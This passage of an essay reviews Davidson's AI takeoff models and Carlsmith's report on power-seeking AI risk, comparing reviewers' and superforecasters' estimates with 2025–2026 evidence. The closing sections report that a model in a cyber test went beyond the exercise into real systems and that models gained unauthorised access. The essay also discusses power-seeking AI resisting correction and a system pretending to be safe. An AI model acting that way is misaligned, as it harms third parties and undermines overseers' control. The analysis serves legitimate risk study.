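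Those concessions make the figure of 0% hard to defend. A sixfold rise takes only seven years at 30% growth. Davidson was asking whether such growth would happen, not whether it would last. Vollrath's argument is a better reason to expect a short explosion than to expect none.

Anton Korinek, who studies the economics of AI, questioned the use of growth in gross world product (GWP) to measure AI's impact. In *Comments on GWP Growth* he imagined two islands that trade, one of humans and one of AIs. The AI economy doubles every year, but human output barely grows, because the humans buy only some of the AIs' services and pay more and more for energy, which the AIs also want. Korinek regarded an AI takeoff with stagnant human output as one of his central scenarios. In that scenario, neither Cotra's definition of transformative AI nor Davidson's definition of explosive growth would be met, even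 though AI had transformed the world. Davidson's takeoff report later measured progress by the share of tasks AI can do, partly because AI's abilities might grow explosively without much effect on GDP.

Korinek also warned against treating growth patterns as laws. He gave the example that extrapolating the growth in animal size from single cells to dinosaurs would predict creatures tall enough to touch the moon by now. Davidson agreed, and revised the report to say that all the growth models might leave out something important.

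World growth of 2–3% a year is not yet evidence for Jones or Davidson over the other, because both would expect similar figures in the early stages of automation. In Davidson's later model, if AI takes over a share x of tasks, output rises to between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³ times its previous level, depending on bottlenecks. Automating 1% of tasks would therefore raise output by only 1–3%, which would be hard to detect within several years of ordinary growth. Automating 20% would raise it by 25–95%. If AI took over most office work and research and growth still stayed at 3%, that would be strong evidence for Jones's view.

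### How long takeoff would last

The growth report left open how quickly the loop would start. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson estimated the gap in effective compute between training AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and training AI that can do all of it. He then estimated how quickly developers would close that gap.

Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to full automation would take four orders of magnitude more training compute, from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, though he thought anything from one to eight orders plausible. He based this partly on GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's. If AI needs two more improvements of that size to go from partial to full automation, the gap is about five orders of magnitude. Evidence from brain size suggested a gap of one or two. If full automation requires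 training on month-long tasks and 20% automation does not, the gap is more than five.

People can cross this gap by spending more on training, building better chips or finding better algorithms. In the full model, this takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about 5 when AI helps with research. If AI takes over half the tasks in research, people can double their output by concentrating on the other half, and a large supply of AI workers could raise the total gain to as much as eightfold. When Davidson ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs, the median fell to 3 years, partly because a large gap is impossible in runs where AGI is easy to train, and partly because research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years.

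The acceleration is greatest near the end. In the data Davidson used, each doubling of total research effort had produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Once AIs do all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run. Without other bottlenecks, each doubling of total research effort then takes about 16% less time than the one before. If each doubling of effort produced less than one doubling of efficiency, progress would slow down instead. In his example, developers train AGI over four months and then use a tenth of the hardware to run 100 million copies as software researchers, compared with perhaps 20,000 good human researchers. Even if improvements had become 100 times harder to find, efficiency would double in about a month. Shortages of chips for experiments could slow this considerably, but he still thought superintelligence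 would probably follow AGI within a year.

Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043. Bio Anchors gave 2053 from the same training requirements, but it assumed less spending and left out the feedback from automation. Davidson kept Cotra's assumption that algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, although most measurements suggested a doubling every one or two years. He called the assumption conservative and said that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

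### The fault a reviewer found first

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an external review written before Davidson's report was published, explained why its input for algorithmic progress might be too low. Davidson's model multiplies computation by software quality, so a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. The reviewer thought the benefit grows with scale, having found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older type of network, widened as training runs got larger. Between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP, a model that treated this advantage as constant would understate it by a factor of about 150. With three such advances, it would understate the combined gain by a factor of several million. The reviewer's view also implies that progress should look faster on harder tasks, so measurements from old image classifiers would be a poor guide.

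This criticism is better than a general complaint that the forecast was too slow, because it identifies the input that later proved furthest off and gives a mechanism. The reviewer also said they would not be shocked if some trick for making models reason step by step carried AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, did not immediately take AI that far, but they were a large gain of a kind that the forecasting model could not represent well.

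By contrast, the reviewer thought Davidson's estimate of the gap was too small. Davidson had used evidence such as the difference in computation between weak and strong Go players, but the reviewer argued that the relevant gap is between the easiest and hardest kinds of paid work. Davidson had also averaged several figures that were minimums, when he should have taken the largest. A wider gap makes takeoff slower, but it can also make takeoff start sooner and bring AGI earlier. If the requirement for full automation is fixed, a wider gap means that AI becomes useful with less computation and has longer to help with research.

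The reviewer also wanted more testing, for example by starting the model in 2012 to see whether it reproduced the next ten years. They doubted that growth could become ever faster if companies need a minimum time to put a new system to work. Davidson concedes in his published summary that the model ignores such delays.

### Crox's rerun

In 2025 John Crox replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and its brain-based training requirement with one that starts from what AI could already do.

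| Change | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None (default settings) | 2040 |
| Measured growth in inputs | late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The second change alone moves the date further than the first does, but it has weaker support. Crox judged that late-2024 systems such as OpenAI's o1 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. He put those systems at roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson's curve has six orders of magnitude of compute between 1% and 100% automation, so full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. METR's tests gave suggestive evidence for the 2.5%, since the best models of the time matched what human researchers achieved in about four hours on research engineering problems. But nobody had measured the share of research that AI could take over.

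Crox also wrote scenarios in which growth slows as training gets more expensive. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in his central scenario, 2026 in the aggressive one and 2035 in the conservative one, with a mean of 2030. The Astral Codex Ten article quotes this mean and gives the original forecast as 2043, which is the median of Davidson's random runs. Crox's figure of 2040 comes from the interactive model at its default settings.

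The growth rates differ for similar reasons. Crox compares growth in effective compute of about 2.5-fold a year under the default settings with about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. The 12-fold figure multiplies a fourfold rise in computation by a threefold gain from algorithms. Alexander's measured figure is 10.7 because he uses 3.6 instead of 4 for the rise in computation. He also gives 3.6 as the forecast for both Davidson and Cotra, rather than the default 2.5 for Davidson.

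The rerun changed the date of takeoff much more than its length. With the default settings, AI passes 20% automation in 2036 and takes about four years to reach 100%. With both changes, it passes 20% in 2026 and takes under three years to reach 100%. So Davidson's estimate of the duration may still be about right, even though his dates look too late.

### Reasons for later dates, and the evidence on automated research

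Trent Kannegieter's review gave five separate arguments for later dates than Davidson's, and Davidson encouraged its publication. Some of the model's simplifications do support later dates, since it leaves out shortages of training data and the time companies need to adopt new systems. Crox added that spending could not keep growing at its recent rate much past 2030 without individual companies paying hundreds of billions of dollars for the next generation of data centres. These are stronger objections to a date in the 2030s than to one in 2028, because the limits would mostly take effect after 2028.

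The model has remained in use partly because there isn't a better one. A commenter on Davidson's post about the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

The report's most distinctive claim, that AI would speed up its own development, contributed little to its early errors. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026 that recursive self-improvement had barely begun to have effects. Until then, progress had been faster than forecast mainly because researchers were improving algorithms much faster than Davidson assumed, though training computation also grew faster than he expected.

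Later forecasters have looked for a more measurable sign that the loop is starting. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that serious self-improvement would begin once AI could handle tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. Whether AI has reached that point depends on the tasks. METR's February 2026 estimate of 12 hours falls well short of it, but the months of easily checked software work that Redwood Research described would pass it. Much of AI research is software work of that kind, though choosing which experiments to run is not. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research as a whole, which is the quantity Davidson's model needs.

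## Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

Cotra and Davidson asked when AI would become very capable and how fast it would change the economy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith asked whether people would keep control of it. He worried that an AI system with faulty goals would have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and that it would then work against anyone trying to correct it. He contrasted such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

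### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to predict what power would do for them, including the effects of having more computing power or trying to stop people from turning them off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, makes plans, but it does not qualify because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it chooses its words to advance some objective. Carlsmith deliberately made these criteria less demanding than AGI, and warned that some systems that meet them might not be very threatening.

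He then gave six claims about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the claims before it are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they would actually meet, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
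4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future could realistically be: 95%.

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He called the numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and the total was about 1% with low values for every premise and about 40% with high ones.

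Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that alignment would be difficult, which is lower than one might expect from someone so worried. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power under any conditions. But developers only need it to behave in the conditions it meets, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it and test it before use. He also thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. However, a system might pretend to be safer than it is, or a company might knowingly take the risk because its competitors would.

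A trillion dollars in damage would still be well short of a catastrophe. It is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and one estimate that Carlsmith cited put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion. Most of the escalation to a catastrophe therefore happens between the fourth claim and the fifth, the step on which reviewers later disagreed most.

### Two rounds of review

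Open Philanthropy published reviews by twelve people, two of them anonymous, who gave their own probabilities and main objections. They included Soares, the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. The group was too small and too carefully chosen for its average to mean much, but the reviewers explained their disagreements, so others could examine their reasons. Lifland, for example, accepted Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility but reached an overall probability of 30%, six times Carlsmith's.

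For a second round, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, who are chosen for their forecasting record. Twenty-one of them completed nearly the same survey, at first working alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in, and reopened the forecasts for final answers in May 2023. The final figures are the medians of everyone's last answers.

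| Claim | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lifland | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| **Stated total** | **5%** | **30%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters gave the first half of the argument a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Their medians imply a 42% chance that people can build these systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to build than unsafe ones, compared with 21% for Carlsmith and 44% for Lifland. Almost all of the gap between Lifland and the superforecasters comes from the second half. If those three claims are true, the implied chance of a catastrophe is 68% for Lifland and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

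The superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith on whether trillion-dollar failures would grow into a permanent loss of human power, which he thought eight times as likely as they did. Their figure is defensible if one expects governments and companies to react strongly to damage on that scale. But forecasters are supposed to assume that the damage has already shown that the usual controls do not work, which makes the figure harder to defend.

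The last row before the total differs from the others because whether permanent rule by AI systems would be a catastrophe depends partly on one's values. Carlsmith regarded it as more a matter of ethics than of forecasting. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is still a tenth of his overall estimate.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their numbers on questions so far beyond their tested record. He had also allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. But he accepted that lower numbers had to make him less confident if higher ones would have made him more so. He moved in the same direction because explosive growth did not seem to be priced into financial markets or expected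 by academic economists either.

The superforecasters' record on AI is a reason for caution, but it does not settle this dispute. In the 2022 tournament, they underestimated the cost of training runs and progress on tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, they gave probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the results that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, while domain experts gave 21%, 25% and 44%. Those errors concern how fast AI improves. In their review of Carlsmith's report, superforecasters were already more confident than he was that capable systems would arrive. Their total was low because they expected people to contain the damage, and a bad record on benchmarks is little evidence about whether people will.

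### The objection to multiplying

Soares objected that the argument treats catastrophe as requiring many things to go wrong, when it may be more natural to ask how many things have to go right to avoid it. One problem is that people dislike giving very high probabilities because it feels overconfident, so adding premises tends to lower the answer. Someone who refuses to go above 80% on any premise cannot get a total above 26% from six premises. Someone who has no idea and answers 50% for every premise gets 1.6% from six premises and 12.5% from three.

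Lifland also argued that the framing hides how many developers there could be. The important question is whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys a system that takes over, but readers tend to picture one system and ask whether it would break free. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so would be 65%. Lifland compared the problem to board games, where players think about which positions would put them on course to win, and suggested doing the same for AI. In one such position, the main companies might slow down together while safer systems police the dangerous ones.

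Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too much, including the misuse of safe AI and risks that have nothing to do with AI. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity was important, and that he could have emphasised it more. Lifland answered that one can leave out the other risks and still ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent a takeover.

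Neither objection shows a mistake in the arithmetic. The fourth premise already covers failures by any developer, so a careful forecaster would count them all. Lifland conceded that the framing should technically be fine. Carlsmith had also discussed the danger of multiplying many stages when he wrote the original report. He pointed out that a short argument can hide necessary steps, and he tried a version with three premises, which also came to about 5%. The matching estimates are weak reassurance, because he deliberately made the versions consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

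The superforecasters' survey tested more directly for this problem, which Yudkowsky had named the "multiple stage fallacy". Each superforecaster was asked whether multiplying their answers gave a higher, lower or equal probability of catastrophe compared with estimating it directly. The group's median answers multiply to about 0.2%, while its median direct estimate was 1%, a difference in the direction Soares would predict. Some of this fivefold gap may be a statistical artifact, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of everyone's products. Even if the whole gap is bias, correcting for it leaves the superforecasters at 1%, which is a fifth of Carlsmith's original figure and a thirtieth of Lifland's.

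### Whether AI would seek power at all

More sceptical critics doubt instrumental convergence, the idea underlying the premises. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would all find power useful and so have reason to acquire it. Thorstad returned to the thesis after his review, arguing in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of it, which none of the leading defences establishes.

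The distinction matters because the weak version is nearly obvious but is not enough to imply a catastrophe. Money is useful for almost anything a person might want, but most people do not rob banks, since they have other values and might get caught. Similarly, an AI system would cause a catastrophe only if its reasons for seeking power outweighed the values its developers trained into it and the risk of being found out. Carlsmith's probabilities allow for this doubt, mainly through the 40% he assigns to alignment being difficult. He also named confusion about planning and agency as one of the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead. But Thorstad's objection is a reason to expect several premises to fail together, which could justify a much lower overall probability than small adjustments to each premise would.

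Carlsmith also had his own doubts about the scenario, because it felt to him like "a very specific way things could go" and he thought visions of this type usually turn out wrong. Another reason for doubt was that the people he discussed it with most, including friends and colleagues, tended to be worried already.

His framework has still been useful to people who disagree with his estimates. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, and treats a system's awareness of whether it is in training or in use as a separate condition. This lets researchers collect evidence on one step without first agreeing about the others.

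### From 5% to double digits

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving reasons or new figures for the premises. Even if he had become certain that people could build such systems and would have strong incentives to do so, his other original figures would have brought the total only to 9.9%. Expecting such systems sooner therefore does not explain the change by itself, unless he was also counting catastrophes outside the six premises. One possible explanation is that he raised his figures for both alignment difficulty and the loss of human power from 40% to 56%, which would bring the total to 10%.

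His latest statement came when he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future. He set no deadline and did not limit the claim to the six premises, so the figure cannot show how much his forecast for 2070 has changed since 2022, though it does show that the superforecasters had not persuaded him to return to 5%.

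This time he gave reasons. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligent AI safe, and doing so made him more pessimistic. He described the plan as either getting lucky or having weaker AI systems solve the problem. Those systems might have faults, people would struggle to check their work, and the research would have to be done quickly under heavy commercial pressure. He did not think Anthropic or anyone else had a plan that a prudent civilisation would accept.

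### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The first premise now looks more likely than the 65% Carlsmith gave it, with 44 years left until 2070. METR reported in its *June 2026 progress report* that AI agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, without seeing the source code. That month METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model still misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research, and METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

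Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that companies might use specialised systems for the work, ones that do not plan or understand their situation. Developers have instead used general-purpose agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part. Some of these agents would not meet Carlsmith's definition, but companies have not avoided systems that plan. Raising his probabilities for feasibility and incentives to 95% and leaving his other estimates unchanged would increase his original total to about 9%.

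Evidence on alignment is harder to interpret. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic describes a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported three other cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

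These cases support part of Carlsmith's third premise. The models overstepped because doing so helped with a task, which is a small-scale version of the reasoning he worried about. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they sought lasting power, though. Anthropic had also described both alignment problems in earlier documentation, so it was releasing models with known flaws. However, the failures happened during tests with safeguards removed, and Carlsmith had expected testing to reveal many problems before they became serious.

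Developers' own assessments have become slightly less reassuring. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky, who had helped run Open Philanthropy when Carlsmith wrote his report, was a co-author. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests partly on the claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

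Outside scrutiny of these claims has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined them for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The lack of a disaster so far is also not good evidence that alignment is easy, because models that cannot yet run long projects reliably on their own would probably have caused little harm even if they were badly misaligned.

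The later premises remain untested for the same reason. No misaligned system has caused anything close to $1 trillion of damage, and Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that any system would do so depend on how people respond to earlier warnings. The responses to the 2026 incidents are a small example. The AI Security Institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic changed its security and alignment practices within a month. Both responses were sensible, but neither required a company to give up a profitable product while its competitors kept theirs.

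Today's incidents can provide very little evidence about whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power, because that question concerns a world where such a failure has already happened. It is also the question on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most. New evidence on capabilities could bring them to full agreement on the first two premises and still leave most of the gap between their totals.
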